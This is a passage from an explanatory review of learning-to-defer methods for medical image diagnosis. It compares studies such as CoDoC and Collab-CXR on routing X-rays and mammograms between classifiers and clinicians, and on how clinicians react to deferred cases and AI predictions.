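With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, minimising this loss gives the best rule. Suppose X-rays of a certain appearance come from infected patients 80% of the time and the clinician classifies 90% of them correctly. The best shares are 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 for "COVID-19", 0.2/1.9 = 0.11 for "no COVID-19" and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so the system defers. If the clinician classified only 70% correctly, the shares would be 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, and the system would diagnose COVID-19 itself.

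This version counts all errors equally and assigns no cost to reviews. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version that weights each option by the difference between its cost and the highest cost of any option. For an infected patient whom the clinician diagnoses correctly, the costs used earlier are 0 for "COVID-19", 50 for "no COVID-19" and 1 for deferral, so the weights are 50, 0 and 49. If the clinician misses the infection, the cost of deferral is 51 and the weights become 51, 1 and 0.

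Joint training can also change what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients and a classifier that can only separate the classes with a straight line. The clinician is always right about the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and doesn't separate the classes well in either. A jointly trained one can leave the larger group to the clinician and fit the smaller group well. An adjustable weight on the first term controls how much the classifier's training depends on images that the clinician gets right.

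This specialisation is risky in a hospital because the classifier may be very inaccurate on the images it normally defers. The hospital could not then safely rely on it when no clinician was available. The classifier might also need retraining if a new radiologist had different strengths. When Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on chest X-rays, they used only simulated clinicians.

The theoretical guarantee is also limited because it assumes a network flexible enough to represent any rule. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) generated data for which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together avoid every error. Training with the 2020 loss gave only 89.1% accuracy, while their new loss, designed for this situation, gave 97.9%.

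### Keeping the diagnostic model fixed

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial diagnostic model. Two-stage learning to defer leaves the model unchanged and trains only a rule that decides whether the model or the clinician makes the diagnosis. The simplest version trains a second model to estimate how likely the clinician is to be wrong, then defers to the clinician if the diagnostic model is more likely to be wrong.

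Mozannar and colleagues compared this approach with joint training on about 4,000 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read. They took the consensus as the true answer and one randomly chosen reading as the clinician's diagnosis. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, including the deferred cases:

| Method | Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | Airspace opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the model's confidence | 97.2% | 89.9% |
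| Comparison of the model's and the clinician's chances of error | 97.8% | 90.5% |
| Joint training, 2020 loss | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Joint training, 2023 loss | 97.6% | 91.3% |

The test sets had about 800 images, so the best and worst figures in each column differ by about a dozen images. The methods also deferred different shares of cases. The randomly chosen reader may have contributed to the consensus, which would make clinicians look more accurate than they are.

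Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the simple comparison first, and these figures support that advice. The comparison needs no change to the diagnostic model, and on these X-rays it scored within a point of the best joint method.

### Adding the ensemble's uncertainty

In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) train 50 networks on the diagnostic task. Another network receives their 50 probabilities and two entropy scores, and outputs either a diagnosis or "defer". One entropy score measures how evenly the networks split their votes.

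Liu and colleagues compared this with a single network that has a "defer" output but no uncertainty information. They chose settings at which both methods had the same F1 score on the accepted chest X-rays:

| Condition | Method | F1 score | Deferred | Sensitivity among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Without uncertainty | 0.96 | 69% | 97% |
| | With uncertainty | 0.96 | 36% | 98% |
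| Collapsed lung | Without uncertainty | 0.84 | 75% | 42% |
| | With uncertainty | 0.84 | 51% | 85% |

Despite the equal F1 scores, the method without uncertainty missed 58% of the collapsed lungs among the cases it accepted, compared with 15% for the method with uncertainty.

But the comparison is between 50 networks and one, and averaging separately trained networks improves the ranking of cases even without a second network. Liu and colleagues did test simple thresholds on two uncertainty scores from the ensemble, but both scores were poor. One was vote entropy, which was always zero because all 50 networks voted the same way on every X-ray. The other uses only the probability of disease, so it treats a probability of 0.1 as more uncertain than 0.9, although both are equally confident. They did not report a threshold on the larger of the two averaged class probabilities, which might have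 achieved much of the same reduction in reviews.

The method also does not compare the model with a clinician. Liu and colleagues had no clinicians' readings for these images, so they assumed the same penalty for every deferral, which means Chow's rule applies. The second network can improve the estimate of the model's chance of being right, but it cannot learn which images a radiologist would misread.

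### CoDoC: learning from past readings

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which learns from past cases. For each case, it needs only the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. CoDoC never processes the image, so it can work with a commercial product whose internals are secret.

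Suppose the model calls an image negative. Deferring it changes the outcome only if the clinicians call it positive. That finds a disease if the patient has one and causes a false alarm otherwise. CoDoC estimates how common each outcome is at each score $z$ and defers when

$$\lambda\, f(z, \text{positive reading} \mid \text{disease}) > (1-\lambda)\, f(z, \text{positive reading} \mid \text{no disease})$$

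where $f$ is the density of past cases with that score and reading, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of finding disease relative to avoiding false alarms. For images that the model calls positive, the rule makes the matching comparison with negative readings. Neither comparison includes a cost for the review.

With few past cases, many cut-offs fit the data equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimated densities to reduce the effect of chance patterns. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing helped on small datasets but made almost no difference on large ones.

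The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. UK screening normally uses two readers, with a third opinion if needed.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
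| CoDoC with first reader, set to avoid false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC with double reading cut the number of readings by two-thirds and performed slightly better than ordinary double reading. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

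The setting that finds more cancers would detect about 32 more than the model alone, but it would also cause about 530 more false alarms, or roughly 17 for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse than the model's because they allow a difference of up to five percentage points. Over 98% of the women in this group do not have cancer, so a five-point difference would mean about 1,270 more false alarms.

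On a US dataset with a different diagnostic model, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half as many readings. However, the test set had only about 30 cancers, so one missed cancer changes sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

CoDoC also adapted to a US population on which the diagnostic model had not been trained. Dvijotham and colleagues refitted only the deferral rule, using 8,783 local cases with 139 cancers. Depending on the setting, CoDoC had either 6.9 points higher sensitivity or 3.2 points higher specificity than the local readers. In the UK data, CoDoC deferred cases from women over 70 more often, although the rule had no information about age. The model had much lower specificity than the reader in this group.

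Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, split evenly between tuning and testing. For three products, deferral to a radiologist raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points at nearly the same sensitivity, but required at least 13, 16 and 5 readings, respectively, for each unnecessary laboratory test avoided. Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on the price of a reading relative to that of a test.

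CoDoC did not improve the two most accurate products. To test whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten ranges of scores for deferral and fitted it to the test cases. Even this unfair advantage brought almost no gain, so no rule based on those scores alone could have done much better, though a rule that also used the image might have. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system.

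All of these workflows are simulations based on recorded decisions. They assume that clinicians would read a deferred case the same way they did in the original workflow.

### Adding AI guidance as a third choice

The routing rule in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) sends each case to the model, a clinician, or a clinician who sees the model's prediction. The third option could help if seeing the prediction improves readings of some diseases and worsens those of others.

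Their main dataset, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays, which up to ten radiologists read with and without AI predictions for 14 conditions. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger collections. The table gives the accuracy for each choice on its own and for the best routing rules:

| | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Clinician without guidance | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
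| Clinician with guidance | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Routing with two choices (ordinary learning to defer) | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Routing with three choices | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the three-choice rule deferred 38.2% of cases. The rule is new in offering guided reading as a choice. Mozannar and colleagues had already tested learning to defer with real human readings of chest X-rays, and CoDoC had used recorded readings of mammograms, although Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first such test on medical images.

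Different combinations of radiologists read different Collab-CXR images, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings of each image into a single probability for each condition. The 92.3% is therefore the accuracy of pooled, guided radiologists. A hospital that sends an X-ray to one radiologist would not get a pooled opinion, and a rule fitted to the pool may not suit that radiologist's strengths.

The accuracy is also per condition, not per patient, so 97.5% across 14 conditions means about one error for every three X-rays. Most conditions are absent from most X-rays, so a reader who never reported anything could also score well. Sensitivity for each condition would be more informative.

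A rule that used only the disease in question, and nothing about the image, also reached 97.5% accuracy. It is equivalent to a 14-row table listing the best choice for each disease. Adding the model's output did not improve accuracy, and adding general image features lowered it to between 93% and 94%. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the rule can identify which patients' images need a clinician.

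This kind of table may not save much work either. If it defers about 38% of decisions, it sends around five of the 14 conditions to a clinician on every X-ray, so a radiologist would have to open every image, though with fewer conditions to check.

The failure of ordinary learning to defer is puzzling. Each choice alone averages about 92%, so for a 14-row table to reach 97.5%, the best choice for each disease must beat the model by 5.5 points on average. Sun and colleagues report that the model did better than unguided radiologists on some diseases, especially fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and fractures. Since the two have almost the same overall accuracy, the radiologists must have done better on others. A two-choice table could use those differences, so it should have beaten 92.0%.

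Sun and colleagues suggest that the two-choice rule overfitted, but a table with 14 rows has little room to overfit. The gap between 92.0% and 97.5% may therefore partly reflect a problem in training the two-choice rule. They could settle this by publishing each choice's accuracy for each disease and the results of the simple tables.

The larger datasets do not resolve the question. They contain real unguided readings, but Sun and colleagues simulated both the model's outputs and the guided readings by flipping true answers at random, with a different probability for each disease. They set the probabilities so that the model was the best choice for 46% to 64% of diseases. This design favors a rule that chooses by disease, and because the flips were random, a rule could not learn to predict errors from the image.

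Earlier evidence suggests caution about guided reading. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found in an experiment with professional radiologists that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. They concluded that it is usually best to assign a case to either a human or the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI assistance. Guidance could still help with particular diseases, but if the average stays the same, it must do comparable harm with others. A hospital would need enough readings of each disease to tell where guidance helps and where it harms, and 324 X-rays contain few examples of the rarer diseases.

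## What clinicians do with the cases they are sent

Radiologists who are right on 95% of a hospital's chest X-rays may not be right on 95% of those a deferral system sends them. Deferred X-rays are not a random sample, and the radiologists know that the system selected them for review. Yet CoDoC's designers and many others estimate clinicians' accuracy from readings made before any system was deferring cases.

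### How deferred cases differ

Images that are hard for a network can also be hard for people. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to sort close-up photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. All five were wrong on the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, they would all have been wrong on about three images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then read 190 of the 823 images, mixed with 80 that all five networks had classified correctly.

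The dermatologists' majority diagnosis was right on 45 of 152 hard images (30%) and 49 of 74 easy ones (66%). These counts exclude poor-quality images and those without a usable majority. The mix of diseases does not explain the difference, although the hard group contained more melanomas. If the dermatologists had recognised each disease as often in the hard images as in the easy ones, they would have been right on about 70% of the hard images.

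This selects harder cases than deferral does, because deferral also picks out many images that the network classifies correctly. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found a much weaker link on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When a classifier's confidence fell by 10 percentage points, human accuracy fell by only about one, and people did better than the classifiers on low-confidence images. But these people were labelling everyday things such as cats and trucks, so many of their errors may have come from haste. Radiologists' accuracy on deferred X-rays probably falls by more than that, though by less than the dermatologists' did.

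Disease may also be more or less common among deferred cases, and this can change a clinician's accuracy even if the images are no harder. Suppose a radiologist recognises 80% of infected patients and 95% of uninfected ones. If 10% of all patients are infected, the radiologist is right on 93.5% of them. If 30% of deferred patients are infected, the radiologist is right on 90.5% of the deferred cases. Accuracy would rise instead for a radiologist who is better at recognising infected patients than uninfected ones.

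Which clinician receives the case also matters. In a skin-cancer comparison that HMP Global Learning Network reported in 2026, doctors with less than three years of dermatology experience were right on 68.2% of cases, the best AI model on 72.2% and dermatologists with more than ten years on 74.2%. The cases were chosen to include uncommon and difficult lesions, according to The ASCO Post, but the model had not selected them for deferral. If the same differences held for deferred cases, sending them to junior doctors would lower accuracy.

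### Telling the reader about the deferral

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people read a deferred image differently depending on what they are told. The researchers recruited 198 people online to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 images that a classifier had deferred, 20 in each of four conditions. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right on exactly half.

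| | Reader told that the classifier deferred | Reader not told |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction hidden** | 61.9% right | 58.4% right |
| **Prediction shown** | about 59% right | about 56.5% right |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. Telling people that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but showing them its prediction did harm.

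All four figures are far below the 96.1% that individual volunteers scored on ordinary images from the same project. The comparison is rough because the volunteers were different people and half of the deferred images were ones the classifier got wrong. Even so, about 96% would have been far too high an estimate of accuracy on the deferred images.

The participants also tended to make the same errors as the classifier. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. When they saw a wrong prediction with no mention of the deferral, their accuracy on those images fell to 41.9%.

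Compared with no message, the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points when it was right. These effects cancel out when the classifier is right on 63% of deferred images. In the COVID-19 experiment it was right on about 85%, so showing the prediction could raise radiologists' overall accuracy if they reacted the same way. Per 10,000 X-rays, it would prevent about 220 wrong readings of images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. But it would leave about 70 more of the classifier's 798 deferred errors uncorrected, and the hospital defers cases to correct those errors.

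Bondi and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for other images or more expert readers. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images took the same test. Both did better when told of the deferral, but the four messages affected them somewhat differently than they affected the main group.

### Wrong advice and experienced doctors

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a wrong prediction. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. They sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first on their own and then with one of several kinds of support.

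Showing clinicians a network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing them only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not help, because it contained too little information to choose among seven diagnoses. Showing similar images with known diagnoses did not help either.

The researchers also tested faulty advice on 155 of the participants. Whenever the network gave the right diagnosis the highest probability, they switched the probabilities to put a random wrong one first. The participants had a median gain of 9.5% with good advice and a median loss of 6.3% with faulty advice. Faulty advice harmed participants at every level of experience, including those with more than ten years.

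Experts resisted advice more often than beginners. They changed 14.7% of their initial diagnoses after seeing the network's probabilities, compared with 26.0% for the least experienced group. When the network disagreed with them, they gave up their own diagnosis 30% of the time if they had been confident and 54% if they had not. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from the time taken to reach a diagnosis, so these two figures are approximate.

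The participants in this experiment had already made a diagnosis when they saw the faulty advice, and it still misled them. A hospital might therefore not avoid the problem by revealing the prediction only after the clinician has made a diagnosis.

### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

The best evidence on chest X-rays comes from the experiment behind Collab-CXR, the dataset that Sun and colleagues used to test guided reading. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists read cases under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray.

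Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' readings with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, because very high-confidence predictions helped but uncertain ones did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved diagnoses.

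Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to two mistakes the radiologists made when combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent evidence even though both they and the AI had assessed the same X-ray.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow in one patient's X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 70%, and the AI also gives 70%. If the two had used unrelated evidence, the odds would multiply:

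$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 5.4$$

These odds correspond to a probability of about 84%. But if both judgements rest entirely on the same shadow, the AI adds no information and the probability should stay at 70%. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, giving the AI too little weight only reduces the benefit of its advice, but counting shared evidence twice can make a diagnosis worse than it would be without the AI.

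The advice to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone accounts for accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI assistance, so better training could change that advice.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the participants and measured errors in their stated probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's advice reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points when the AI's own error was below 20 points, but increased it by 16.8 points when the AI's error was above 80. AI errors that large barely affected the overall average because they occurred in only 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 in the lowest range.

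An AI prediction that is off by more than 80 points is a confident error, the kind a trust model is meant to defer. If a hospital sent that prediction along with the X-ray, it would give the radiologist the most harmful advice in these data. An ordinary entropy threshold mostly defers uncertain predictions, which Agarwal and colleagues found also did harm on average. With either system, it seems safer to send the X-ray with the clinical history and a notice of deferral, but without the prediction.

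That recommendation combines separate findings, because the radiologists never received a case as a deferral. It is also unclear which radiologists could safely see the prediction. Tschandl and colleagues found that less experienced participants gained more from good advice, although the correlation was weak. Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor familiarity with AI predicted who would benefit. They suggest testing how each radiologist responds to AI assistance on representative cases before deciding whether to provide it.

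### Teaching people when to rely on a classifier

Training could help clinicians recognise the kinds of cases a classifier gets wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested a short course of nine examples. An algorithm picks the examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that should most improve a simulated learner's decisions about when to rely on the AI. For each example, the learner:

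1. answers the question or lets the AI answer it
2. sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and which of the two it would have been better to rely on
3. sees two similar examples that mark where the AI's strength or weakness ends
4. writes down a rule, such as "the AI is good at questions about music"

The researchers tested this course on questions about Wikipedia passages, with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. They divided 150 online workers equally into three groups, which took this course, a course with examples chosen by another method, or no course. Everyone then answered 15 test questions.

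Workers who took the new course scored an average of 58.2 out of 100, barely above the 57.6 average for workers who took no course. However, only the workers without the course could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The course may therefore have made up for not seeing the answer, but the experiment had no group with neither the course nor the AI's answer.

Half of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right rules, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. They may have been more careful workers, so the difference does not show how much the rules helped. Even these workers often relied on the AI for topics where it was always wrong.

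A medical version of this training could, for example, teach radiologists that a classifier is weak on bedside X-rays. But a real classifier's errors rarely fall into such clear categories, and hospitals would have to repeat the training whenever they updated the classifier.

### Counting the errors of both

Each deferral exchanges the classifier's chance of error for the clinician's. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024, Konuk, Welch and colleagues add the two kinds of error together:

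$$R(c) = R_{\text{model}}(c) + R_{\text{clinician}}(c)$$

Here $c$ is coverage. The first term is the share of all patients whose cases the model accepts and misdiagnoses, and the second is the share whose cases it defers and the clinician misdiagnoses. An ordinary risk-coverage curve leaves out the second term, so deferring every case appears to eliminate all errors.

The COVID-19 experiment did not include clinicians, but its counts show how the calculation works. The table gives the total number of errors per 10,000 X-rays for the vision transformer with dropout, assuming that radiologists misread 2%, 5% or 10% of the deferred images:

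| Entropy threshold τ | Deferred | Errors accepted | Total errors, 2% misread | Total errors, 5% misread | Total errors, 10% misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,272 | 267 | 312 | 381 | 494 |
| 0.3 | 3,079 | 175 | 237 | 329 | **483** |
| 0.2 | 3,990 | 103 | 183 | **303** | 502 |
| 0.1 | 5,166 | 46 | 149 | 304 | 563 |
| 0.05 | 6,069 | 22 | **143** | 325 | 629 |

With very accurate radiologists, the strictest threshold gives the fewest errors. If radiologists misread 10% of deferred images, any threshold stricter than 0.3 adds more errors than it removes. A real radiologist's error rate would probably fall as the system deferred easier cases, so the error totals at strict thresholds may be too high.

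Konuk and colleagues found the same pattern with real readings. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres and took the diagnosis from tissue examination as correct. From a group of 66 doctors, about 14 had assessed each patient's images. Doctors made more errors on cases where the model's predictions were less certain, but they still did better than the model on the least certain cases.

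As doctors handled more cases, each system's results improved up to a point and then got worse. On images from types of ultrasound machine that the model had not been trained on, the best systems had F1 scores about 4% higher than doctors alone or the model alone, and took 75% less of the doctors' time.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. The researchers picked the best uncertainty score and the best coverage by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that a threshold chosen on one group of patients may not suit a new hospital. The doctors' assessments were also recorded in advance, so deferring a case could not change their accuracy the way it did in the Serengeti experiment.

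### A department with 200 studies a day

Suppose a radiology department receives 200 chest X-rays a day and a radiologist needs an average of three minutes for each, so reading all of them takes ten hours. Deferral reduces the reading time, but deferred X-rays may well take longer than the rest. Bondi and colleagues, for example, estimated five to ten seconds for a difficult wildlife image and one second for an easy one. The last column of the table assumes that a deferred X-ray takes twice as long as any other and that reading all 200 still takes ten hours.

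| Review rate | X-rays to read | Time if all take three minutes | Time if deferred X-rays take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no deferral system) | 200 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 50% | 100 | 5 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 20% | 40 | 2 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

At a review rate of 50%, the department would therefore save a third of its reading time instead of half. Auditing one in 20 accepted X-rays, at three minutes each, would add 15 to 25 minutes a day. The number of deferred X-rays would also vary by chance, from about 29 to 51 on most days if the review rate averaged 20%.

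If the department's results resembled those of the COVID-19 experiment, the classifier would be wrong on about 10 of the 40 deferred X-rays at the lower review rate and 15 of the 100 at the higher one. At the higher rate, radiologists would spend at least three more hours a day on review and could correct about five more errors. If they corrected only half of those errors, as the Serengeti participants did, each additional correction would take more than an hour.

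### Learning to dismiss the notice

At the higher review rate, a radiologist who sees the classifier's diagnosis with each deferred X-ray will agree with it most of the time. If 85% of the diagnoses are right, about one in five runs of ten X-rays will contain no errors. The radiologist may conclude that a deferral notice means little, start reading deferred X-rays more quickly, and accept the classifier's diagnosis unless something is obviously wrong.

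Ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal that radiologists were copying the classifier. A radiologist who always agreed with it would be right on 85% of the deferred X-rays but would correct none of its errors. The department should therefore track the share of the classifier's errors that radiologists correct. Hiding the prediction would also help, because radiologists could not copy it and would take longer to learn that most deferrals were unnecessary.

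None of these experiments measured whether readers come to dismiss deferral notices. The closest evidence is from Tschandl and colleagues, whose participants could enlarge similar images with known diagnoses to help them decide. They enlarged few images at first and fewer as the test went on. The researchers blamed the laziness of human minds in a blog post about the study, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*. But this kind of support did not improve accuracy and took about three times as long to use as the other kinds tested, so ignoring it was reasonable.

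The Serengeti test lasted 20 to 30 minutes, too short to show how weeks of deferred cases would affect the people reviewing them. Yu and colleagues could not analyse how radiologists' responses to AI assistance changed over time because their experiment presented the conditions in random order.
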